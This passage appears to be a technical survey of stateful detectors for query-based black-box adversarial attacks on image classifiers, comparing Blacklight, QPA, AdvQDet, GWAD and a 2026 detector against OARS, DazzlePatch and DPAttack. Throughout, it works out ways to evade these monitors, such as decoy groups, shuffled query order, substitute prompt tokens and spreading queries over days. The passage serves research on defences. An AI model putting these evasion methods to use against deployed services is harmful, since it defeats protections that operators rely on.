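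An attacker could probably still search for the radius, using an image whose label is clear enough that noise at the tested radii doesn't change it. If a ten-class service answers flagged queries with a random label, nine in ten of those answers will be wrong, so the attacker can count the wrong labels in a batch of 20 to estimate roughly how many queries collided. During the attack, the attacker could no longer tell which answers to discard. But at a radius where only 5% of queries collide, a few random answers would do little harm to an average over the batch.

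Wang and colleagues suggest returning the stored answer to the earlier, similar query, which is harder to notice. Around an image with a clear label, the stored answer and the true one are the same, so the test just described would find nothing. The attacker would have to test near a decision boundary, where similar images can have different labels. The stored answer would be easier to notice if the service returned scores, because two different images almost never get exactly the same probabilities.

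### What the attack costs

At $1.50 per thousand queries, the average successful NES attack on CIFAR-10 costs $2.31. Feng and colleagues estimate that NES needs about 900 queries without a detector, so Blacklight adds less than a dollar. HopSkipJump on ImageNet costs about $41, and they attribute about $18 of that to the detector.

These figures exclude failed attempts. If HopSkipJump succeeds on half of the images and every failure runs to the 100,000-query limit, the attacker sends about 127,600 queries and pays $191 per adversarial example. Giving up earlier would save much of this, since successful attempts averaged fewer than 28,000 queries. For NES on CIFAR-10, failures raise the average cost only to about $3.80.

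The price of an attack also depends on whether the service rejects flagged queries or bans the accounts that send them. Wang and colleagues found that Blacklight first flagged HopSkipJump with OARS after about seven queries on CIFAR-10, no later than without OARS. A rejection costs the attacker almost nothing, but each ban would mean buying another account. *Query Provenance Analysis* recorded an NES run on ImageNet in which 2.6% of 3,075 queries, or about 80, were rejected. At a dollar per account, banning an account for each rejected query would have added about $80 to a query bill of less than $5.

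Feng and colleagues treat the cost of accounts as negligible. Against Chen and colleagues' detector, which bans accounts, they found it simpler to run unmodified attacks from a few accounts than to use OARS. The comparison would be different if the detector checked queries against a store shared across accounts and banned an account for every flagged query. That policy would also harm ordinary users more, because one false alarm in 500 queries would be enough to lose an account.

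### The range between detection and useless gradients

A similarity detector can stop gradient estimation if the smallest radius that passes is too wide for a useful estimate. On CIFAR-10, queries pass Blacklight at radii from about 0.015 upwards, and NES still works at 0.05 or more. The Blacklight paper tests radii and noise levels as if no radius could both pass and give a useful estimate.

Li and colleagues' noise test missed this range because the attacker did not use the blinding noise in the gradient estimate. OARS instead widens the sampling radius, so the only extra error comes from curvature.

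HopSkipJump has a similar margin. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues searched for a Euclidean radius between 1 and 2. At the edge of the budget, a distance of 2.8 from the original image, even a radius of 1 is about 1,100 times the usual one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already found that the attack works about equally well with a radius of 0.55 times the current distance, or about 1.5 at a distance of 2.8.

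Hooda and colleagues found that wider spacing still makes each gradient estimate worse, so the attacker compensates with more queries. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 1.7 times as many queries against Blacklight as it did without a detector. The search for the radius may have used 200 of the 640 extra queries.

The range is probably narrower on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues' searches ended at about 0.018. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, NES still succeeded on about three in four images at a radius of 0.05, so a detector that forced the radius that high would stop some attacks but not most.

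Blacklight would have to become much stricter to do even that. According to the bin-crossing model, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the necessary radius on CIFAR-10 only from about 0.015 to 0.026. Reaching 0.05 would take a further increase in radius about twice as large, and the false positive rate is already close to 1%.

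## Detectors built after 2023 and the adaptive attacks they were tested on

OARS evades Blacklight and PIHA because both compare queries in pairs, so an attacker only has to keep each new query far enough from every earlier one. Later detectors are designed to make this harder. Two appeared in 2024: Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), which adds up similarities over long chains of queries, and AdvQDet, which measures similarity with a neural network trained to ignore adversarial noise. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a detector that also checks whether the classifier's answers to similar queries are related over time.

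OARS rarely or never succeeded against these detectors when their designers tested them, but some of those tests were much less demanding than the ones Blacklight failed.

### QPA adds up weak similarities

QPA treats every query as a point in a graph. For each new query, QPA computes a PIHA fingerprint and finds the stored query that shares the largest fraction of it. QPA joins the two queries with a line only if this fraction reaches a threshold $T$, and it labels the line with the fraction.

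To set $T$, the defender loads about 1,000 ordinary images and takes the 90th percentile of their similarities, presumably those between each image and its best match. If the similarities came from random pairs, nearly every new image would exceed $T$ with at least one of the thousand, but in one experiment in *Query Provenance Analysis*, 84% of ordinary queries linked to nothing.

Each query adds at most one line, so a connected group $G$ of $m$ queries has $m-1$ lines. QPA gives the group an anomaly score, which is the sum of the labels:

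$$\mathrm{PAS}(G)=\sum_{\text{lines in }G}\text{similarity}=(m-1)\,\bar s,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity. OARS lowers $\bar s$, but the attack still has to send hundreds of queries, so $m$ keeps growing. A hundred queries with an average similarity of 0.3 score about 30, while two identical photographs score 1.

QPA then applies Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers. It takes the highest score, subtracts the mean of all the scores and divides by their standard deviation. If the result exceeds a critical value, the group is an outlier, and QPA repeats the test on the rest. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

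Ordinary images sometimes form large groups too, so a graph neural network makes the final decision from the group's shape and the similarities between its queries. Gradient estimation produces a star of queries around one image, and each step of the attack starts a new star. QPA judges only groups of more than 15 queries and rejects the queries it identifies as part of an attack. In a test with HopSkipJump, removing the neural network raised the false positive rate from practically zero to 5.3%.

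With the full design, the false positive rate averaged 0.04% when attacks made up 1% of the traffic. On frames from 100 YouTube videos, QPA flagged 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA. This is an advantage over pairwise detectors, which flag the second frame from a still camera as readily as an attack query.

### How QPA fared against OARS

QPA's designers ran OARS on 100 images per setting, with a limit of 100,000 queries. The table gives the attack success rates.

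| Attack with OARS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Celebrity portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| HopSkipJump | 10% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| QEBA | 6% | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Square | 7% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| SurFree | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average is about 4%, and query blinding did even worse, at 0.3%. The highest rates, for Square and QEBA on CIFAR-10, come from images on which the attack needed fewer than ten queries. QPA can't detect these attacks because it does not check groups of queries that small.

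In one NES run on ImageNet, for example, no single similarity would have triggered a pairwise detector, but the group's score rose with every query. The attack stopped without succeeding after 614 queries.

The Square result is less reassuring than it looks. *Query Provenance Analysis* lists its Square Attack under the $\ell_2$ norm, whereas Feng and colleagues ran theirs under $\ell_\infty$. Its success rates for Blacklight and PIHA on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet match those of Feng and colleagues exactly, so the paper probably reuses their figures, in which case its comparison for Square mixes two norms. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, reported that an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ Square Attack beat QPA on 32.5% of ImageNet images.

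### What an attacker could still try against QPA

An attacker could escape QPA with a sampling radius so wide that the queries no longer link together. OARS can in principle search for such a radius, because QPA keeps rejecting queries until they stop joining the flagged group. But OARS searches a fixed range, and the QPA experiments kept the default settings, which Feng and colleagues had chosen without this detector in mind. The attacks ended when they found no usable direction or step size. We can't tell whether no useful radius existed or one lay outside the range.

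The QPA paper argues that larger steps would make the attacks fail, but it cites earlier papers, including the Blacklight paper, instead of testing this. The Blacklight result is poor support, since OARS later succeeded with wider spacing than the Blacklight tests had suggested was possible.

None of the attackers in these tests knew QPA's features. But the PIHA fingerprint, unlike Blacklight's, has no secret salt, so an attacker who knows the design could compute offline which queries the detector would link and send only the others. This would at least save the queries that OARS uses up on rejections, and it would show directly whether any radius useful to the attack is wide enough to avoid linking.

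Mixing in unrelated images does not help the attacker evade QPA, because these images are not grouped with the attack queries and adding them cannot lower the detector's sum. QPA flagged 96% of the queries from unmodified attacks even when 99% of the traffic was ordinary.

Decoys that resemble one another might help, because Grubbs's test compares each group's score with the others. If $k$ of $N$ groups have the same high score and the rest score about zero, the test statistic is roughly $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$, which falls as $k$ grows. Among 1,000 groups, about 53 with the same high score would be enough for the test to flag none of them. If the test covered only the 20 groups that QPA keeps in memory, three would be enough. An attacker could build decoys from noisy copies of other photographs, though each decoy would take as many queries as the attack itself.

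*Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA) reports no test with deliberate decoys. Its closest experiment ran four attacks at once on different images, and QPA still flagged 94% of their queries.

An attacker can also spread queries over many days, because QPA clears its store every 24 hours. Its designers calculate that an average attack of 6,721 queries would take 333 days, at the roughly 20 queries a day possible before detection. But by the same calculation, SurFree takes about four days on CIFAR-10, while HopSkipJump takes 65 days on CIFAR-10 and about two years on ImageNet. The attacker could also work on many unrelated images in parallel.

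### AdvQDet trains an encoder to ignore the attack

AdvQDet goes back to comparing pairs of images, but with a much better measure of similarity. It uses the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. The encoder turns an image into 512 numbers that describe its content. Wang and colleagues add 20 trainable inputs, called prompt tokens, which the encoder processes together with the image. They train these tokens on ImageNet as follows:

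1. Make two altered versions of a photograph, $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$, with random changes such as cropping.
2. Make an adversarial copy of each, using five steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that follows the gradient. No pixel value may change by more than 8 of 255 levels.
3. Adjust the tokens so that the two altered versions get similar encodings, and so do the two adversarial copies, while different photographs get dissimilar ones.

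For the first pair, the loss is

$$\ell(\tilde x_i,\tilde x_j)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(E(\tilde x_i),E(\tilde x_j))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(E(\tilde x_i),E(\tilde x_k))/\tau\big)},$$

where $E$ is the encoder with its tokens, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant and $k$ runs over the altered images in the training batch. The loss is small when the partner $\tilde x_j$ is far more similar to $\tilde x_i$ than anything else in the batch. A second loss of the same form covers the adversarial copies, and each counts for half.

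The 2019 similarity encoder also learned to match altered copies of images, but its designers made those copies with random noise and simple transformations. AdvQDet's training includes perturbations computed with gradients, which makes it much better prepared for an attacker who targets the encoder.

AdvQDet flags a query if its cosine similarity to any stored query, from any user, exceeds 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs or 0.90 for larger photographs. A lower threshold flags more queries. Wang and colleagues suggest returning stored answers to flagged queries, which can reduce a gradient estimate to zero. This happens in NES if every neighbour in a batch gets the same stored scores, because the opposite pairs cancel exactly. It also happens to HopSkipJump's corrected estimate if every neighbour in a batch gets the same label.

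Wang and colleagues did not measure a false positive rate. They argue that natural images are spread out enough for a strong encoder to separate them, and that a false alarm does little harm because the detector returns the stored answer for the similar image. But that answer is only right if both images belong to the same class. Ali and colleagues later used AdvQDet's threshold for traffic signs and measured false positive rates from 0.5% to 73%, depending on the sign. A driver-assistance system that sends an image of an 80 km/h sign could then get the answer for a different speed limit.

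### AdvQDet's three adaptive tests

The first test of AdvQDet was part of the OARS rerun in which the attacks beat Blacklight on 37% to 100% of images. All six attacks failed against AdvQDet on every image, and it raised its first alarm after about three queries on average. This result is convincing, and Ali and colleagues also found a 0% success rate against AdvQDet when they reran OARS with the Square Attack in 2026.

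OARS could adjust the sampling radius in this test, but spacing queries further apart helps less against the encoder than against hashes. Random noise that changes most of Blacklight's hashes leaves the picture recognisable, and the encoder learned to give recognisable copies similar encodings. To evade it, an attacker would probably have to add so much noise that the classifier could no longer recognise the picture either. Wang and colleagues do not report the similarity of encodings at different radii, which would show how close the noise needed to evade the encoder is to the most the classifier can tolerate.

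In the second test, the attacker knows the CLIP encoder but not the prompt tokens. After each step of the black-box attack, the attacker takes ten PGD steps against plain CLIP. In the third test, the attacker has the complete detector and takes these steps against the tuned encoder instead. The target classifier remains a black box in both tests.

Wang and colleagues show the results only as similarity curves for the first 50 queries on ImageNet. Similarity stayed high when the attacker knew only CLIP and fell slightly when the attacker had the tuned encoder. More prompt tokens made detection easier. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as detected if any query crossed the threshold, which happened within the first five queries.

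These two tests give the attacker more knowledge than an OARS attacker has, but they establish less about the outcome. An early alarm does not stop an attack by itself. The 2019 detector raised alarms in every unmodified Boundary Attack, yet every attack succeeded. AdvQDet's effectiveness depends on how many later queries pass, but Wang and colleagues give neither the coverage nor the attack success rate for these tests. They report that white-box attacks took roughly 100 times as many queries to converge, which suggests that some did converge.

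The attacker also seems not to have made full use of the encoder. An attacker with the encoder can check any number of candidate queries offline and discard those that resemble a stored query. The candidates may also exceed the perturbation budget. If the prompt tokens are secret, an attacker could train substitutes, since Wang and colleagues published the training method and the code. How well queries that evade the substitutes would evade the real tokens is an open question.

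Unrelated images do not hide an attack from AdvQDet as long as the attack's earlier queries remain in the detector's store. An attacker could instead try to push those queries out. Wang and colleagues give the example of a store that holds 100 queries from each of a million users, which takes about 191 gigabytes. Filling it would cost $150,000 at $1.50 per thousand queries. The defence is much weaker if the store is small, and Wang and colleagues do not recommend a size.

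### Phase 1 of the June 2026 detector

Lee and colleagues begin with a weakness of fast similarity checks. Comparing every part of one image with every part of another would be ideal but takes too long, so detectors compare a sample of hashed windows. An attacker can evade them by making queries that look alike but share few of those windows. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this with a modified Boundary Attack that evades Blacklight.

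Their own detector has two phases. Phase 1 sorts similar queries into groups. It rounds each pixel value $x_i$ to

$$\left\lfloor\frac{(x_i+s)\bmod N}{q}\right\rfloor+B_i,$$

where $s$ is a secret salt, $N$ is the top of the pixel range and $q=80$ is the bin width. The random number $B_i$ is 1 with probability $(x_i\bmod q)/(wq)$ and otherwise 0, where $w$ is the number of values in a window. A value near the top of its bin is therefore the most likely to move up. With windows of 20 values, that happens at most 5% of the time.

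Blacklight's bins are 50 levels wide, so an attacker needs more noise to move pixel values into another bin than with narrower bins. The random rounding is supposed to hide exactly how much noise is needed. The salt as printed would not help with this, because it lies between 0 and 1, and a shift that small never moves a whole-number pixel value into another bin. The code presumably uses a larger salt.

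The detector then samples 45 windows from a CIFAR-10 image, or 75 from an ImageNet image. It counts the query as similar if more than 33 windows match stored ones on CIFAR-10, or more than 7 on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues accept many false alarms in this phase and leave the next phase to remove them.

### Phase 2 looks at the order of the answers

Once a group has at least 15 queries, Phase 2 takes the label predicted for the first query and lists the classifier's probability of that label for each query, in order of arrival. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers and this probability tends to drift. Lee and colleagues expect no such trend in ordinary similar images, such as stills from a surveillance camera. The service must store these probabilities but doesn't have to reveal them, so the check can also protect a hard-label service.

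To look for a trend, the detector uses the Ljung–Box test. Let $\hat\rho_k$ be the correlation between the list of $n$ probabilities and the same list shifted by $k$ places. The test computes

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $h$ is the largest shift considered. The p-value is the chance of a $Q$ at least this large if the probabilities were unrelated to one another. The detector flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025, so a higher threshold is stricter. On sequences of 15 queries, a threshold of 0.01 caught 52% of attacks with no false positives, and 0.025 caught all of them with 2% false positives. That 2% is about what a threshold of 0.025 should produce by chance.

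The assumption about camera stills is questionable, since a scene usually changes gradually and the classifier's probabilities may change with it. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues shuffled the stills, which removes any trend. A second experiment, which kept successive stills in order, is better evidence. The detector flagged none of 100 such sequences on either dataset, nor any of 100 sequences of noisy copies of an image, but it flagged all 100 attack sequences. Blacklight flagged almost all the camera sequences as well.

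The main experiment mixed ordinary images with the first 50 queries of each of five attacks, including HopSkipJump with frequency mixup, an adaptive attack meant to evade Blacklight. Averaged over the five attacks, the true positive rate was 100% on both datasets, and the false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The paper defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but then they would have to add up to 100%, and on ImageNet they add up to 106%. A 6% false positive rate is far too high for most services if it is a share of ordinary queries, but it may be acceptable if it is a share of flagged queries.

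### The boundary-proximity detector

Lee and colleagues compare their second phase with an earlier detector called Boundary Detection, which they credit to a 2022 paper by Xiu-Chuan Li and three co-authors. Boundary Detection also uses the classifier's probabilities, but not their order. If the two largest probabilities for a query are nearly equal, the query lies near a decision boundary, and Boundary Detection flags an account that sends many such queries. PredCoin also relies on near-ties, but evaluates each query separately.

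The 2026 detector does not build on this one, and the paper does not test them side by side. Lee and colleagues object that an attacker can spread near-boundary queries over several accounts, and that an attacker who has reached the boundary is already close to success. The second objection applies mainly to score-based attacks, which start from the original image and reach the boundary late. HopSkipJump finds the boundary in its first round and stays near it for thousands of queries, so the detector would have plenty of time to catch the attack.

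An attacker could widen the sampling radius to avoid near-ties, but the PredCoin calculations suggest that the radius would have to be very large. Mixing in queries on unrelated images may be easier, but this helps only if the detector flags accounts by their share of near-boundary queries rather than by the number. The 2026 paper mentions only "a significant number" and gives neither a threshold nor a false positive rate.

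### OARS against Phase 1 alone

Lee and colleagues ran OARS only against Phase 1. They combined it with HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack on 20 images from each dataset, with a limit of 50,000 queries, and neither attack succeeded on any image. The table gives the standard deviation, on the 0–1 scale, of the noise that the OARS search selected.

| Data and attack | Blacklight | Phase 1, ordinary rounding | Phase 1, random rounding |
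|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| ImageNet, Boundary | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Phase 1 roughly doubles the radius needed to evade detection. Random rounding slightly lowers the radius that the search finds. Lee and colleagues explain that two similar queries sometimes pass by luck, so the search stops at a radius too small to evade detection reliably. An attacker could correct for this by sending more test queries at each radius.

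Gradient estimation may still work even at the larger radii, since NES worked at 0.05 on most images in the earlier experiments. Lee and colleagues did not test NES.

The failures on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence, because the same attacks also failed every time against Blacklight there. The ImageNet result is more informative, since both attacks sometimes succeeded against Blacklight there. Still, zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. This test is weaker than the one that broke Blacklight, which used six attacks, 100 images per setting and twice as many queries.

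### Hiding the trend from Phase 2

An attacker who gets past Phase 1 never reaches Phase 2, so Lee and colleagues had a reason to run OARS on Phase 1 alone. An attacker could instead let Phase 1 group the queries and try to hide the trend from Phase 2. This would allow the small radii that give the best gradient estimates, but nobody appears to have tested it.

An attacker can easily remove part of the trend. The neighbours in an NES batch all surround the same image and have independent noise, so their probabilities show no serial correlation if the attacker sends them in random order. Phase 2 should then flag a stretch of such queries only about 2.5% of the time. HopSkipJump's batches have the same property. The detector may have caught the attack because its first 50 queries include the initial boundary search, in which the probabilities change systematically.

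The attacker could hide the remaining trend among noisy copies of the original image. Unlike unrelated photographs, these copies would join the attack's group in Phase 1, and sequences of them were counted as harmless in the detector's own tests. If only a random quarter of the group's queries belong to the attack, the correlation between neighbouring answers falls to a quarter or less. Since $Q$ is a sum of squared correlations, the trend's contribution to $Q$ falls to about a sixteenth for a list of the same length. The attacker would need four times as many queries.

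## Newer attacks: replaced borders, randomised queries and learned evasion

AdvQDet detects queries even when they are spaced further apart, because its encoder still matches a noisy copy to the original picture. In June 2026 Ali and colleagues presented DazzlePatch, an attack that replaces most of the picture. Each query keeps the centre of the attacked image and surrounds it with part of another photograph. They describe the attack as a descendant of query blinding, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019.

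### A new border for every query

Let $x$ be the original image, $\delta$ the perturbation found so far, and $h_t$ the photograph that supplies the border of query number $t$. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 in the central square and 0 outside it. The attacker sends

$$q_t=m\odot(x+\delta)+(1-m)\odot h_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images value by value. The attack works as follows on ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

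1. Cut out a central square of 160 or 170 pixels a side, which is 51% or 58% of the picture, and paste it into a new photograph. The photographs come from a set of 993 pictures of snowmobiles and snowploughs, and no run uses one twice.
2. Perturb the centre with a standard black-box attack. Ali and colleagues used the Square Attack with 700 queries and up to 170 squares at once.
3. When the classifier first mislabels a composite, keep going and raise its confidence in the wrong class.
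4. Put the original border back, which gives $x'=x+m\odot\delta$.

The final image meets the $\ell_\infty$ budget because the attack leaves its border unchanged and changes no value in its centre by more than $\varepsilon$. The composites far exceed the budget, but the budget does not apply to queries.

In an ordinary gradient-estimation query, the sampling radius determines both the distance the detector measures between queries and the size of the perturbation the attacker tests. DazzlePatch separates the two. If pixel values vary across photographs by about a quarter of their range, replacing 49% of an ImageNet picture moves it by an $\ell_2$ distance of roughly 96. A perturbation of 0.05 throughout the centre has an $\ell_2$ norm of only 14, and the attacker could make it much smaller without bringing the queries closer together.

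Pixel distance alone is not enough to evade AdvQDet, though. With random noise as the border, the detector flagged 99.57% of queries and the attack succeeded on 5% of images. The encoder largely ignores noise and checkerboard borders and compares the centres. Real photographs work because they add content, but their quality matters. In one test, AdvQDet flagged 45% of queries with borders from ordinary photographs and 97% with borders from enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

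### What the borders cost the attacker

The attacker wants to know how $\delta$ affects the classifier's answer for $x$, but measures its effect on a composite image, half of which shows a snowplough. Even unlimited queries would only give the best perturbation for an average composite, which may not be the best one for the original. The classifier may also mislabel a composite because of its border, and this error disappears when the border is removed. The third step leaves a margin for the change from composite to original. Without this step, success against AdvQDet in a single run fell from 21.0% to 13.5%.

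Changing the borders also makes the measurements noisy. If swapping the border typically changes the loss by $s$ and the attacker averages over $k$ borders for each candidate perturbation, the comparison of two candidates has a random error of about $s\sqrt{2/k}$. Against AdvQDet, Ali and colleagues used $k=3$, which gives an error of about $0.82s$ and means the attacker can test only about 233 candidates with 700 queries.

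The border error limits how small the attacker can make the measured change. The Square Attack avoids the worst of this problem because it makes changes as large as the budget allows. NES would amplify the error because it divides by its small sampling radius. Giving both queries of an opposite pair the same border would cancel the error, but the two queries would then be nearly identical. DazzlePatch replaces the bias from a wide radius with another bias and some noise, and experiments are needed to determine whether this is an improvement.

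The attack pseudocode published by Ali and colleagues would not work as printed. It starts with a best loss of 10,000 and accepts a candidate only if its loss is higher. An ordinary classification loss never gets near that value, so the procedure would return the original image unchanged. Starting at 10,000 makes sense if the attack minimises the loss, as the Square Attack does with the margin of the correct class, but the procedure should then accept candidates with a lower loss. In the text, however, they describe maximising the loss and the confidence in the wrong class, which would require a very low starting value.

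The pseudocode also perturbs the latest candidate even if the previous step rejected it, and it does not check for detection, although according to the paper only unflagged queries update the attack. When AdvQDet returns stored answers, an attacker can recognise flagged queries by their repeated scores. The released code presumably avoids these errors, since the pseudocode could not have produced the paper's results.

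### Three detectors

The tests covered QPA, AdvQDet and GWAD, a detector from 2025. GWAD computes the difference between each query and the next, then the cosine similarities between these differences, and passes a histogram of 256 similarities to a trained classifier.

Ali and colleagues evaded GWAD without a new attack, by running the ordinary Square Attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with up to 8,000 queries each. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of the images, and GWAD flagged 0.7% of the queries. However, GWAD's designers had limited the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to a tenth of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, and only 14.9% of the images met that limit. The result at a budget of 0.01 is therefore more damaging to GWAD, because 63.7% of images were misclassified within the designers' limit, at a coverage of 8.7%. Shortening GWAD's histogram to 16 values raised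 coverage to about 40% but hardly lowered the success rate.

Ali and colleagues tested QPA and AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet images, comparing DazzlePatch with a Square Attack that changes many squares at once but keeps the original border. They restarted each attack with new random choices on the images where it had not yet succeeded, and raised the budget in later runs. The success rates are cumulative across runs.

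| Detector | Runs | Largest budget used | Square, success | Square, coverage | DazzlePatch, success | DazzlePatch, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | 1 | 0.05 | 59.5% | 17.2% | 34.5% | 2.6% |
| QPA | 5 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 20.1% | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| QPA | 10 | 0.07 | 88.0% | 15.4% | 77.0% | 2.9% |
| QPA | 15 | 0.09 | 96.0% | 10.7% | 87.5% | 2.6% |
| AdvQDet | 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 99.7% | 21.0% | 40.6% |
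| AdvQDet | 5 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 99.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% |
| AdvQDet | 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 99.7% | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| AdvQDet | 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 99.7% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| AdvQDet | 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 99.7% | 75.5% | 53.0% |

Against QPA, DazzlePatch's new borders greatly reduced the number of alarms, as intended, but the Square Attack succeeded more often in every comparison. QPA let through more than 80% of the Square Attack's queries, so the attacker had little to gain from better evasion and still had the full disadvantage of measuring on composites. DazzlePatch would be the better choice if alarms had serious consequences for the attacker. If every run used all 700 queries, it would set off about 18 alarms per image in the first run, compared with about 121 for the Square Attack. OARS with the Square Attack did far worse than either, succeeding on only 4% of images in one run.

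The borders helped DazzlePatch against AdvQDet. At 99.7% coverage, the Square Attack gets about two useful answers in 700 queries, so its successes are mostly lucky first guesses, and each restart adds another guess. Guessing alone reached a success rate of 24.5% after ten runs and 49.0% after 22, which took almost twice the original budget. The information that DazzlePatch obtained from unflagged queries added 14.5 percentage points at the original budget and 26.5 points at the larger one.

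The often-quoted 75.5% therefore combines results from three budgets. Of the 151 images that were successfully attacked, 78 succeeded at AdvQDet's own budget of 0.05, another 30 at 0.07 and 43 at 0.09. The attacker also needs the defender to clear the store before each restart. With daily clearing, the restarts would take about three weeks, although the attacker could work on many images during that time. The finished image also shows the original border, so if the attacker sends it and it fails, the whole picture is already in the store and a second version would collide with it.

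Alarms are still frequent. At 40.6% coverage, one run sets off about 284 alarms, or some 1,350 per successful image in the first run. This would be very expensive if the attacker lost an account with each alarm.

### Rules for testing a detector

Ali and colleagues propose that every evaluation of a stateful detector should:

- measure the false positive rate;
- include attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget;
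- restart attacks with different random choices;
- try several realistic perturbation budgets;
- include an adaptive attack designed to pass the detector.

The rule about false positives has the clearest support. At the threshold AdvQDet uses for larger photographs, some ImageNet images resembled an image of a different class closely enough to cause an alarm. Across seven selected classes, the rate ranged from 6% for lemons to 58% for great white sharks. For skin photographs, Ali and colleagues found a rate of 97% when they compared images of one type of cancer with images of harmless marks. They suggest that retraining the prompt tokens on such data might help.

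The case for the $\ell_\infty$ rule is weaker than it looks because the experiment can't separate the effect of the norm from that of the larger budget. The Square Attack's success rate against QPA was 32.5% under $\ell_\infty$ and 1.0% under $\ell_2$, but the $\ell_2$ budgets were 0.5 and 1.0. If these are plain Euclidean distances, they are tiny, since an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to 19.4 on an ImageNet picture. The experiment does show that QPA's earlier tests missed an easy attack.

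It is sensible to require restarts for any detector that must empty its store. The results would be easier to compare if the budget stayed the same across restarts, because a cumulative rate over three budgets does not measure how the detector performs at any one of them.

### Cropping the borders away

DazzlePatch relies on the detector comparing whole composites. Ali and colleagues therefore tried random resized cropping, where the defender keeps a random part of each incoming image and enlarges it to full size. Cropping removes some of the border, so the repeated centre fills more of the image that the detector compares.

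Cropping raised AdvQDet's coverage in the first run from 40.6% to 55.9% and lowered DazzlePatch's success from 21.0% to 11.0%. Success after ten runs fell from 39.0% to 21.5%, and success after all 22 runs fell from 75.5% to 49.0%. The paper's abstract reports this last difference, 26.5 percentage points, as a reduction of 26.5%.

Better detection probably explains only part of this, because the success rate almost halved in the first run while the share of queries that passed fell by about a quarter. Random cropping also changes the classifier's input, which adds noise to every answer the attacker gets. Testing cropping without the detector would have separated the two effects. Ali and colleagues do not report how cropping affects accuracy for ordinary users.

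An attacker can also adapt to the cropping. One run used a smaller centre of 130 pixels, 5,000 queries and 20 borders per candidate. At a budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 17% of images, and coverage dropped to 16.9%. The attacker tried about 250 candidates, only slightly more than the 233 in the original attack, and used the extra queries to measure each candidate more accurately.

A detector could also look for the repeated part directly. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker may keep the important region and vary the background, so they define similarity as the smallest distance between any two sub-images. The first phase of their method approximates this measure and might be harder for DazzlePatch to evade than AdvQDet is, but nobody appears to have tested this.

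### Randomised sign patterns against Blacklight

Smaller changes can evade Blacklight, because a hash changes as soon as one value in its window crosses a bin edge. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack called DPAttack that Blacklight never detected on ImageNet. Blacklight detected six rival attacks in 95% to 100% of runs.

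DPAttack in effect searches for the signs of the gradient using only large changes to the image, instead of estimating gradients from close neighbours. It assigns every pixel value a sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and looks for the smallest size $r$ at which the classifier mislabels $x+rd$, where $x$ is the image and $d$ is the pattern of signs. It builds the first pattern from the image's frequency statistics, which takes no queries. It then flips the signs of whole groups of values and keeps a flip if it brings the decision boundary closer.

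Against Blacklight, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise $\xi$ to the pattern and sent

$$x+r\,\mathrm{clip}(d+\xi,\,-1,\,1).$$

Clipping ensures that no value moves by more than $r$. The experiments used the image classifier ViT-B-32, with at most 100 queries per image and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The goal was to get any wrong label, and an attack counted as a failure if Blacklight flagged even one query. The table gives the results for two versions of DPAttack. One uses a fixed block size for the frequency statistics, and the other uses some queries to choose a size for each image.

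| | Fixed block size | Chosen block size |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no detector | 44.5% | 48.0% |
| Success against Blacklight, no added noise | 22% | 24.5% |
| Detection rate, no added noise | 78% | 76.5% |
| Success against Blacklight, added noise | 41% | 43% |
| Detection rate, added noise | 0% | 0% |

The attack with noise is adaptive, since Liu and colleagues added the noise specifically to change Blacklight's fingerprints. Their rivals got no such modification. The fair comparison is between the unmodified attacks, and there DPAttack's detection rate was 77% or 78%. It owes this modest advantage to speed. The share of attacks that escaped detection almost equals the share that succeeded, so the attacks that escaped were mostly those that finished before their first collision. (In the version with the chosen block size, more attacks succeeded than escaped, which is impossible under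 the stated rule, but the difference is only one point.)

The design does explain why the noise weakens the attack so little. At $r=0.05$ each value moves by about 13 levels out of 255, so noise that is small relative to the perturbation can still push many values over a bin edge. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in $\xi$, two queries with the same sign pattern would share only 2% to 3% of their windows under the bin-crossing model. The average perturbation would shrink by a fifth. HopSkipJump at its usual radius cannot use noise in the same way, because noise large enough to change its fingerprints would obscure the differences it tries to measure.

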